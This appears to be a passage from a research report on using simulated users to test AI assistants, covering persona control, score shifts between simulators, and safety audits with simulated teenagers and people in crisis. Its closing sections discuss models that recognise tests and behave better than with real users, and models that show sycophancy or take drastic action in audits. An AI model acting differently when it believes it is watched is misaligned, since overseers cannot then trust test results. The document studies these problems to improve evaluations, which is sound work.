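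Questions like these can miss drift in behaviour, since a simulated user can describe itself correctly and still act differently. Rewarding consistency could also distort the shop's test, because the impatient customer should be calm at first and angry after the second mistake, and a measure of constant mood would count that change as drift. The shop should instead check whether the customer still gets angry when the second mistake comes late in the conversation.

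A program can also track patience outside the model. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) gives the simulated user a patience budget. Each clarifying question from the assistant uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. The count can't drift, although the model may still express impatience badly.

A tester can also adjust the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does this for traits such as impatience and scepticism. The tester still needs to check other traits, because Ren and colleagues cite studies in which steering one trait also changed others.

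### A check for the impatient customer

Many tests of personas check only whether the requested trait appears. *MatrAIx* (2026), for example, compares groups of simulated people that differ in one attribute and uses a language model to judge whether that attribute shows in their behaviour. A tester also needs to measure the traits that should stay the same.

*ECom-Bench* (2025), a customer-support test, varied its simulated customers' mood, patience and clarity. With calm, patient and clear customers, the assistant succeeded in 58.3% of single attempts. Making them impatient lowered this to 48.1%, and making them vague lowered it to 45.0%, whether they were patient or impatient. If an "impatient" setting also makes customers vague, vagueness could account for the entire drop that appears to come from impatience. The test used only 20 tasks, chosen because persona strongly affected them, so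 the figures are rough and the differences are probably larger than usual.

The shop should begin with two prompts that differ only in the customer's patience, keeping the task, the order number and the rule for revealing that number the same. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) similarly changes the user's expertise while holding the task instruction fixed. The shop should also remove any other lines that imply patience or impatience. In experiments with *PersonaForge* (2026), removing any one of three overlapping parts of a persona changed little, but removing all three changed most of the measured behaviour.

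Next, the shop should give both customers the same recorded conversation up to several fixed points and compare their next messages. This prevents a problem with free conversations, where an early difference changes the assistant's replies, which then change the customer's later messages. The shop can then let both customers talk freely to the assistant and measure how well the assistant does.

Suppose that 500 trials with each customer give these invented results.

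| Measure | Patient | Impatient | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry message after the second mistake | 4% | 71% | Yes |
| Mentions a refund in the opening message | 80% | 62% | No |
| Gives the order number before the assistant asks | 6% | 7% | No |
| Assistant completes the return | 78% | 60% | This is the test result |

The setting made the customer angry at the right time, but it also made the opening message vaguer. The assistant hadn't replied yet, so it can't have caused the vagueness. The shop therefore can't attribute the 18-point drop in success to impatience alone.

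The order number seems unaffected, but a real change could go undetected in a small sample. With 500 trials each, the 95% margin of error on the one-point difference is about three points, so a shift of more than about four points is unlikely. With 50 trials each, the margin would be almost ten points, too wide for the shop to conclude much. Jain and Sandhu report a price of under two cents per conversation, so simulating the customer in all 1,000 conversations would cost less than $20.

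The shop can now state in both prompts that the customer asks for a refund in the opening message, then repeat the check. If the two customers mention the refund equally often and the assistant's success still falls by nine points, that drop is a better estimate of the effect of impatience. The shop must also measure the anger again, because holding one attribute constant can weaken the one under test.

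## Whether a more realistic simulated user changes the result of a test

Changing only the simulated user can change an assistant's score a great deal. Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the assistant on the same 65 maths and programming tasks with three simulated users. It succeeded in 74.6% of conversations with GPT-4o as the user, 73.2% with GPT-4o-mini and 57.4% with UserLM-8b.

"Flipping the Dialogue" concludes that the lower score, from the test with UserLM-8b, is the more realistic estimate because UserLM-8b behaves more like a person. If that is right, a developer who tests with a prompted user overestimates the assistant's score by about 17 percentage points. But UserLM-8b also leaves out requirements and adds some of its own, so it may have caused some of the failures.

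### Where the 17 points went

Each task came with a list of three to eight pieces of information, so a language model could check afterwards which ones the user had conveyed. Each simulator held ten conversations per task. A conversation counted as a success if the assistant gave a correct answer at any turn. The results differed sharply between the two kinds of task.

| Measure (%) | Maths, GPT-4o as user | Maths, UserLM-8b | Programming, GPT-4o as user | Programming, UserLM-8b |
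|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information conveyed | 97.1 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| Conversations with added demands | 0.5 | 40.2 | 1.1 | 45.5 |
| Assistant succeeded | 85 | 46 | 70 | 63 |

The overall averages imply that only about 20 of the 65 tasks were maths problems, yet these account for about 12 of the 17 points by which the score fell. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary. The programming tasks included some optional pieces, such as a clarifying example, and the two simulators conveyed almost the same share of the information in these tasks. The score therefore fell most on the tasks where omitting information did the most harm.

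A user's omissions can lower an assistant's score even if the assistant is as good as before. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 74.6% of conversations when the user states every requirement. If the user then omits a requirement in 10% of conversations, and all of those fail, success drops to 0.9 × 74.6% = 67.1%. That would account for 7.5 of the 17.2 points lost.

In maths, the effect could be much larger. Suppose every problem contains five facts. UserLM-8b would have left out an average of 1.2 facts per conversation. If each incomplete conversation lacked two facts, 59% of conversations would be incomplete, and an assistant that solved 85% of the complete problems and none of the others would score 35%. If each incomplete conversation lacked three facts, it would score 52%. The actual score of 46% lies between the two, so omissions alone could explain the whole drop in maths. The published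 averages can't confirm or rule this out because they combine complete and incomplete conversations.

The seven-point drop in programming is better evidence that a more natural user makes the assistant's job harder, but the added demands complicate the comparison. About a third of them were example test cases, a fifth were names for functions or variables, and another fifth were restrictions, such as not using Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. An assistant that followed a mistaken example would write the wrong program. Chance may also explain part of the drop, since there were about 45 programming tasks.

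### Separating the simulator's errors from the assistant's

Real people also leave things out, so a tester shouldn't remove every omission but should check whether the simulator omits as much as people would on the same tasks. A tester can't use the 96% coverage of the real users in Gul and colleagues' study to judge this, because the requirements came from those users' own conversations and left out anything they had forgotten to mention. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, where people received a scenario in advance, about half of the first messages examined lacked necessary information.

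The score with real people may well lie between 57.4% and 74.6%, since the agent on τ-bench did worse with people than with most prompted simulators but better than with UserLM-8b. Confirming this would require testing with real people on these 65 tasks.

The assistant can also share the blame for an omission. If a shoe customer never gives an order number and the shop's assistant never asks for it, the assistant has failed at part of its job. If the assistant asks and the simulated customer replies "ok thanks", the simulator is at fault. A tester can sort failed conversations in three steps:

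1. List any requirement that the user omitted, contradicted or invented.
2. If something is missing, add one user message that supplies it and let the assistant try again.
3. If the assistant now succeeds, check whether it had asked for the information earlier. If it had, the simulator caused the failure. If it hadn't, the assistant failed to ask. If it still fails with everything it needs, the error is its own.

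When a simulated user invents a demand, the test should instead check whether the assistant did what the user asked. Discarding every conversation with an omission would be easier, but too many of the remaining tasks would be simple.

The tester should sort a sample of real conversations in the same way. *CUEing User Simulators* does this on τ²-bench, attributing each failure to the agent, the user or the environment. It then compares the user's share of failures between simulated and real conversations, and checks whether the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both. The simulators that most resembled people did not always best reproduce the agent's successes and failures.

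### Assistants trained with different simulated users

UserLM-8b and GPT-4o differ in size and original training as well as in method. Suh and colleagues removed the differences in size and original training from their experiment on training assistants by basing all four simulators on the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

One simulator had a plain prompt, a second added real users' opening messages, and a third added both those messages and random personas. The fine-tuned simulator also began with real opening messages.

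Each simulator was used to train a separate copy of a small assistant with 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning rewarded the assistant for conversations that two language models rated as helpful. The starting assistant, the scoring instructions and the training method were the same for every simulator.

The 283 human participants preferred the assistant trained with the plain prompt to the untrained one in 50.6% of choices. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one in 58.1% (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%), a modest improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of the conversation, though some found its replies too long.

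However, the plainly prompted simulator wrote its own opening messages, so the two simulators differed in more than fine-tuning. On WildBench, the set of 1,024 tasks that language models judged, real opening messages account for about a third of the gap between the plain prompt and fine-tuning. These messages may also explain part of what people noticed.

Using a larger simulator produced a clearly better assistant only if the simulator was fine-tuned. The benefit of fine-tuning also depended on the task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more of WildBench's requirements than the one trained with a simulator given the plain prompt, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths or coding, where Suh and colleagues suggest that success depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem.

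This contrasts with the UserLM-8b test, where the choice of user mattered most in maths. The two results are compatible if missing facts caused most of the drop in maths, since no training lets an assistant solve a problem without the numbers it needs. WildBench can't settle this because it barely tests whether an assistant can gather information over several turns. It gives the assistant a real conversation up to a certain point and grades only the next reply.

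### The same assistants with five simulated users

Suh and colleagues also had every assistant talk to every simulator, which they call cross-simulator evaluation. They included the simulator fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, which was not used to train any of the assistants. The table gives average scores out of 100 from the language-model judges. Each row is a simulated user, and each column after the first is an assistant, named after the simulator used to train it.

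| User in the test | Untrained | Plain prompt | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The scores depend heavily on which simulated user the assistant is tested with. The assistant trained with the plainly prompted user scores 88.5 when tested with that user and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. Suh and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different simulated users, because a cooperative user makes any assistant look better.

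The ranking of the assistants changes less. All five simulated users rank the same assistant first and the untrained one last. But the plainly prompted user ranks the assistant trained with it second, only 0.2 points behind the first, while both fine-tuned users rank that assistant fourth, about ten points behind. People who compared these two assistants preferred the top-ranked one 57.3% of the time, so a developer who tested only with the plainly prompted user would have missed a difference that people noticed.

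The plain prompt's lack of realism may not be the only cause of this result, because one of the two assistants had trained with that exact simulated user and may have learned to do well with it in particular. Neither assistant had trained with the two better prompts, which put the winner 4.6 and 5.0 points ahead. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by also testing an assistant with a simulator it did not train with, even if only prompted simulators are available.

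The length of the conversation can also affect the result. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with real openings. The gap between them grew as conversations got longer when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed about the same when the prompted simulator with real openings did. A test of one or two turns could therefore miss part of the difference.

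### What a training result shows about testing

The user study shows that conversations with the fine-tuned simulator taught an assistant something people value, but not that the simulator's scores match the scores people would give, or that the failures the simulator provokes would occur with people.

A simulated user can be useful for training an assistant even if it is too unrealistic to measure the assistant's performance accurately. Robot developers, for example, often train robots in simulations with randomly varied friction and lighting. No single simulation has to match the real room, because a robot that copes with all of them will probably cope there too. Similarly, a simulated user that is vague far too often could teach an assistant to ask good questions, yet give a badly wrong estimate of how often the assistant succeeds with real customers.

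Bernard and Balog make this distinction formally. A simulator for training should choose its actions as users do. A simulator for testing should satisfy

|M(assistant, users) − M(assistant, simulator)| ≤ ε

where M is a measure of performance, such as the success rate, and ε is the largest error the tester will accept. Their finding that the two aims can conflict is only an illustration, because a formula with invented settings for patience and attitude decided which conversations had succeeded.

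Suh and colleagues also caution that their result may not carry over to τ-bench, which has long, detailed instructions. Their study covered only English, and the participants did only writing tasks.

### Absolute scores

How realistic a simulated user needs to be depends on what the test is for. Estimating an absolute score, such as the share of returns that a shop's AI assistant will complete, requires the most realism. Simulated users must show every behaviour that makes the task easier or harder about as often as real customers do, unless the errors happen to cancel out.

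In Seshadri and colleagues' study, changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's score by nine points. Anyone who reports such a score should therefore also name the simulator.

Phan and colleagues point out that a simulator can match people's style without making the task as difficult as people do. Their own simulator, MIMESIS-9B, matched difficulty well, with a calibration error of 0.069 on τ-bench, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. This is good evidence that training a simulator can make absolute scores more accurate in customer service, but a shop would still need some conversations with its own customers to measure the simulator's error with them.

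### Rankings of assistants

A ranking can still be correct despite large errors if they affect all the assistants equally. Bernard and Balog give an example with two assistants that succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator estimates 5% and 80%, and another 15% and 25%. Both rank the assistants correctly, but a developer who used the first would greatly overestimate how much better the second assistant is.

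The ranking of two assistants changes when the simulator lacks a behaviour that one handles better than the other. Suppose the shop compares assistant A, which asks for missing details, with assistant B, which guesses. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Customers | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Give every detail | 78% | 82% |
| Leave out a detail | 70% | 30% |
| Real mix, 40% leave out a detail | 74.8% | 61.2% |
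| Simulated mix, 20% leave out a detail | 76.4% | 71.6% |

With a simulator that always gives every detail, the shop would choose B, the worse assistant. With one that leaves out details half as often as real customers do, the shop would choose A, even though the estimate for B would be ten points too high. In this example, the shop would choose A as long as the simulator omits a detail in more than about 9% of conversations. Ranking assistants therefore requires less precision than estimating their absolute scores, but the simulator must show the behaviours that one assistant handles better than the other.

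Plain prompting is sometimes good enough, as when Dou and colleagues' simulated students ranked nine maths tutors in almost the same order as people did. In a harder test, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues had six simulators work with nine agents on projects such as web apps and designs, based on 351 real sessions. They compared each simulator's ranking of the agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions, and separately measured how closely the simulators resembled real users as a group and as individuals. All scores run from 0 to 100.

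| Simulator | Ranking | Resembles users as a group | Resembles individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Detailed user profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Detailed user profile, GPT-5.6-Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Detailed user profile, GPT-5.6-Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

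The simulator that ranked the agents most accurately was not the most realistic on either measure. MIMESIS-9B, which had estimated success rates well on τ-bench, ranked the agents least accurately. It received only the user's goal and the agent's messages, which may have made it hard to judge the files the agents produced.

These differences are uncertain because the rankings cover only nine agents, which form 36 pairs. The best simulator put 30 pairs in the same order as the reference ranking (a Kendall correlation of 0.67), and Sonnet 5 put 26 (0.44). A difference of four pairs could easily be due to chance. A single language model also labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias it has could make the rankings agree more than they should.

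Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and praise its work more warmly. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing sets of simulator measures they tested detected it. A biased user can still write natural messages and pursue the right goal. A developer ranking assistants should therefore check that the simulated user judges them all by the same standard.

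### Finding failures

A tester who only wants to discover what can go wrong needs the least overall realism. One conversation is enough to reveal a fault, and a person can read it to check that a real user might have written the messages and that the assistant had the information it needed. Naous and colleagues recommend simulated users here as an efficient way to find flaws that affect many people.

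Variety among simulated users matters more here than how typical they are on average. In Naous and colleagues' test, two conversations about the same task shared 60% of their vocabulary when GPT-4o played the user and 29% when UserLM-8b did. In a task about sorting numbers, for example, some of UserLM-8b's users asked to "ignore" numbers outside a range, while others asked to "keep" those inside it. An assistant that can handle only one of these wordings has a real fault, even if the simulator has other shortcomings.

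If the tester relies on the simulated user's reactions, the simulated user must also notice bad work. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner, while another delivered only text prompts for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so a tester who looked only at the user's satisfaction would have missed the second agent's failure.

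Measures of realism can favour simulated users that approve broken work. When Zhou and colleagues instructed simulated users to do this, those users almost always scored higher than normal ones on the realism measures from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users. A simple check is to give the simulated user work with a known defect, such as a refund to the wrong card, and see whether it objects.

The number of failures found with a simulated user is a poor measure of how often they happen to real users. If UserLM-8b exposes 30 faults and a prompted simulator exposes 10, the developer has more faults to fix, but can't conclude that the assistant fails three times as often as previously thought. A test without failures also doesn't show that the assistant is reliable, especially if the simulated user volunteers every detail and accepts every answer.

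## Simulated users in safety testing

Safety testers want to know how an assistant treats people who are in distress, hostile, or looking for it to confirm a false belief. They are a small share of users, but there can still be very many of them. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, cite an OpenAI report that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT.

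A simulator that faithfully reproduces ordinary use would rarely produce people in crisis. If the assistant fails in 1% of conversations with them, a tester needs about 300 such conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If one conversation in 1,000 is with a person in crisis, the tester needs a random sample of about 300,000 conversations.

In safety testing, the tester asks the simulator directly for a particular kind of user, such as a person in crisis, and can accept spelling or message lengths that differ from the average user's. But the simulator has to portray that user accurately. If it plays a person in crisis as someone having a bad week, a good result doesn't show how the assistant would respond to people in crisis.

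### Whether the requested user appears

Bentley and colleagues evaluated VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, each specifying the person's level of risk and how openly they talk about it. Each of three prompted models played all ten profiles with each of three chatbots, which gave 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and a language model scored it with the same rubric.

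The automatic scores were reliable. The model agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77.

The simulated users were less reliable. The clinicians' ratings matched the requested level of risk 71.6% of the time, and the clinicians saw less risk than the prompt specified in 53 of the 59 mismatches. Their ratings matched the requested level of disclosure only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from guessing among three levels, so a tester couldn't use the disclosure labels in these prompts to compare how chatbots treat reserved and open people. One simulated user refused to play the role.

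Reserved users matter in safety testing because an assistant can more easily miss a risk that someone only hints at, but prompted models tend to say too much. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas, including mental health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to be "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. The simulated users also tended to reveal more about their relationships and plans, and often expressed joy. These averages cover all 16 areas, so the difference may be larger or smaller for people in distress.

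### Changing one reply from a teenager

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) controlled both the simulated user's persona and what the user did at particular moments. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a prompted GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager. When the chatbot offered outside help or refused a request, a program copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as accepting the refusal in one copy and pushing back in another.

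The researchers ran 983 versions of the scenarios with 18 chatbots, producing 32,555 conversations. In about half of them, the chatbot's instructions gave the user's age range and told it to put safety first. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without these instructions and 24.9% with them. Pushing back made several kinds of failure more common, by the following percentage points.

| Type of failure | No added instructions | Instructions about teenagers |
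|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnosing a mental-health condition | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Giving medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnosing a medical condition | 7.3 | 4.5 |

When the teenager declined outside help, failures to discourage emotional dependence on the chatbot rose by 17.6 points without the instructions and 1.6 points with them. When one of the nine chatbots with saved reasoning identified a risk but skipped a step the criteria required, its stated reason was almost always the teenager's refusal. A simulated user who accepts every suggestion would rarely expose this problem.

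The evidence for the simulated teenager's realism is thin. Four clinicians compared two candidate simulators and gave GPT-5.6 Terra 12 ratings, seven of "very realistic" and five of "mostly realistic". No teenagers checked the messages. The automatic judge agreed with most clinicians on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied. On 58 ratings of what the chatbot did, agreement beyond chance was 0.66. The differences between matched copies are more trustworthy than the absolute failure rates, since many errors by the simulator or judge would affect both copies.

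### Users who want agreement with a false belief

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defined 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as having the chatbot confirm a harmful belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

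Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and their behaviour tended to get worse as conversations went on. They did significantly better with psychologically healthy simulated users who had the same six aims, so the requests alone don't explain the failures.

Twenty-seven clinicians rated parts of these conversations, giving them an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and calling only 1% clearly artificial. Their ratings of the chatbots' behaviour correlated with the automatic judge's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge's ratings thus matched a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did, but the clinicians often disagreed among themselves.

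The results don't show how often chatbots harm real patients, because the simulator was instructed to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail and could end the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed. The choice of simulator and judge may also affect the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10, when Claude models played the user and judged the result, and 1.9 when GPT-5 did both. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that 1.9 is still below the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the main test. However, those two scores come from different simulated users, and Suh and colleagues warn against comparing such scores.

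Clinicians can approve a simulated user whose messages still differ from real ones. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) based 30 personas on 40 documented cases. Clinically trained raters confirmed that the simulator expressed distress and delusions as intended, but its messages were more stylised than real chat logs. A stronger check is to compare failures in simulated and real sessions, as Zhu and colleagues did for the mental-health chatbot Ash, but few testers have as many real sessions.

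### Hostile roles played by assistant models

Developers train assistant models to be honest and considerate, which could make them poor at playing people who are neither. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model scored how well each performance matched the character's traits.

The average score was 3.21 for highly moral characters, 3.14 for flawed but good ones, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed and the selfish characters. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with open aggression.

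This suggests that a prompted model might play a dishonest customer of the online shop badly. A real customer who has worn the shoes for a month might calmly claim that they arrived damaged, while a simulated one might just shout at the assistant. Shim and colleagues' procedures made prompted models insult and threaten an agent, so open anger seems easier to produce than a plausible lie. Yi and colleagues studied fiction and models from 2025, so the effect may differ in customer service or with newer models.

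The same softening might explain why clinicians often rated suicide risk lower than the level Bentley and colleagues had requested. But the chatbot may also have calmed the simulated user, or the clinicians may have defined the risk levels more strictly.

Refusals can also affect scoring. Mock and colleagues had to use an older model to examine the chatbots' reasoning because Claude Sonnet 5.5, their main judge, refused to read it.

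### What fine-tuned simulators don't learn

A fine-tuned simulator has less of an assistant's politeness to overcome, but it can learn only from the users in its data. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 on the non-toxic part of WildChat-4.8M, and Suh and colleagues used the same collection for their later simulator. This public version contains 3.20 million conversations and leaves out 1.54 million toxic ones, about a third of the original collection.

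Such a filter probably removes mostly sexual content. In the original WildChat data, 88.5% of the toxic user messages were sexual, according to one of the filters that Zhao and colleagues used. A calm message from someone in despair might well pass the filter, but hostile messages are more likely to be removed. Because the filter removes whole conversations, it also removes the polite messages that came before an insult. A simulator trained on the remaining data therefore has few examples of how a frustrated customer becomes abusive.

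Simulators built from base models carry the opposite risk. Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM-8b may produce toxic language more readily than an assistant model, because its base model probably had no safety training. They did not measure how often this happens.

Simulating a hostile user requires some toxic language, but the same language would spoil a test with an ordinary customer. A general toxicity filter on the simulator's output would keep it out of ordinary tests but make hostile-user tests impossible. The tester should instead check each message against the behaviour requested for that user. People who read the transcripts may also need support, which Bentley and colleagues made available to their clinicians.

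### Better messages for Petri

Weilnhammer and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool for testing how AI models behave, to run their conversations. In a Petri audit, an auditor model receives a scenario, writes the user's messages and invents the results of any tools the target model uses. A judge model then scores the target's behaviour.

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to make the user's messages more realistic. They built generators that receive a description of a message, such as a short complaint about a late parcel, and write the message itself. The study compared four models:

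- **Llama 3.1 405B, a base model given many examples.** Its input was a long list of descriptions, each followed by the real message it described, with a new description at the end for the model to follow with a message of its own.
- **Llama 3.1 70B, a base model fine-tuned** on 200,000 pairs of descriptions and messages.
- **DeepSeek V3.1, a base model fine-tuned** on 20,000 such pairs.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5, a prompted assistant model,** with and without examples.

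Messages from all three base models were much harder to tell from 100 real WildChat messages than Haiku's were. Haiku did much worse than Llama 405B even when both received 64 examples, so examples alone don't explain the difference. The fine-tuned models followed the descriptions better than the others, and DeepSeek did best.

The researchers then tried the generators on 45 coding requests from one researcher's own work, which differed from WildChat, and all of them did worse. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model seemed to adapt best, though the ranking is uncertain with so few requests. The base model with examples adapted poorly, so in this test fine-tuning did not make the generator less adaptable than giving it examples did.

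They also tried adversarial training, with a generator and a discriminator that learned in turn after every batch. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant model. Training never stabilized, and they soon gave up. A similar method worked for UserLM-2.0, so their failure doesn't rule out the approach.

### What the judge noticed instead

The researchers next gave Petri's auditor access to Llama 405B with examples. They ran ten audits in each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To measure realism, they showed a judge a test and a real conversation and asked it to identify the test. The real conversations came from 25 WildChat users in strange or vulnerable situations. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, so 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

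The generator raised the win rate from 23% to 47% for the first message alone, but brought no improvement for complete audits. Fine-tuned DeepSeek might have matched the auditor's descriptions better, but the win rate for first messages was already close to 50%, so improving their wording further would have helped little.

The judge's reasoning shows why. With the generator, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour less often as a sign of a test, but it still cited the harmful situation and how the conversation developed, for example when the user's demands escalated unnaturally.

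The judge also mistook some real conversations for tests, and in those cases it often mentioned the harmful situation but rarely the other two signs. Because the judge also flags real people in trouble, a tester can't remove the harmful situation without removing the users the test is about. A tester can correct the escalation, which is a fault of the simulation.

### Why recognised tests are harder to trust

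A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and fails 1% of those, but fails 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use. The measured failure rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, while the rate with real users would be 10%. Running more of the same tests would reduce random error but would not correct this underestimate.

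*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites two measurements of this problem. Some models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 17% to 21% of audits, and when models compared Petri audits with real transcripts, they rated the audit as less realistic 95% of the time. The first figure excludes suspicions that a model doesn't voice. The second probably overstates the problem, because a model in a real conversation has no other transcript to compare and hasn't been asked to look for a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues add that current models rarely appear to exploit knowing that they are being tested.

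The auditor can also hide the fact that the target said it was being tested, because Petri normally lets the auditor return to an earlier point and try again, including after the target says this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the target says nothing about a test on the second attempt, it is unclear how to count the result.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make everything the auditor does more realistic. The auditor drafts four versions of each step before taking it. A copy of the target model criticises each version, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The table gives the realism win rates for complete audits.

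| Target model | Ordinary audit | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The revised audits remained far from 50%, and they followed their intended scenarios less closely. They also revealed different failures. Harmful requests became more gradual and less obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with them more often. Both Claude models also gave in more often to a sympathetic user who pushed back once. A tester could therefore miss sycophancy if the simulated user's demands are too blunt. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour, partly because the revised audits no longer put it in the artificial situations where it had taken drastic action.

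Another approach starts from a real conversation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. These audits had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for Petri audits written from scratch. The judge also read the real part of each continued session, which favours them in the comparison, and the 90 audits came from only ten sessions. Still, the result supports the Fellows' conclusion that the situation matters more than the wording.

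Doing the same for people in distress would require real conversations with them. These are among the most private conversations a company stores, and anyone who uses them for testing needs strong safeguards.
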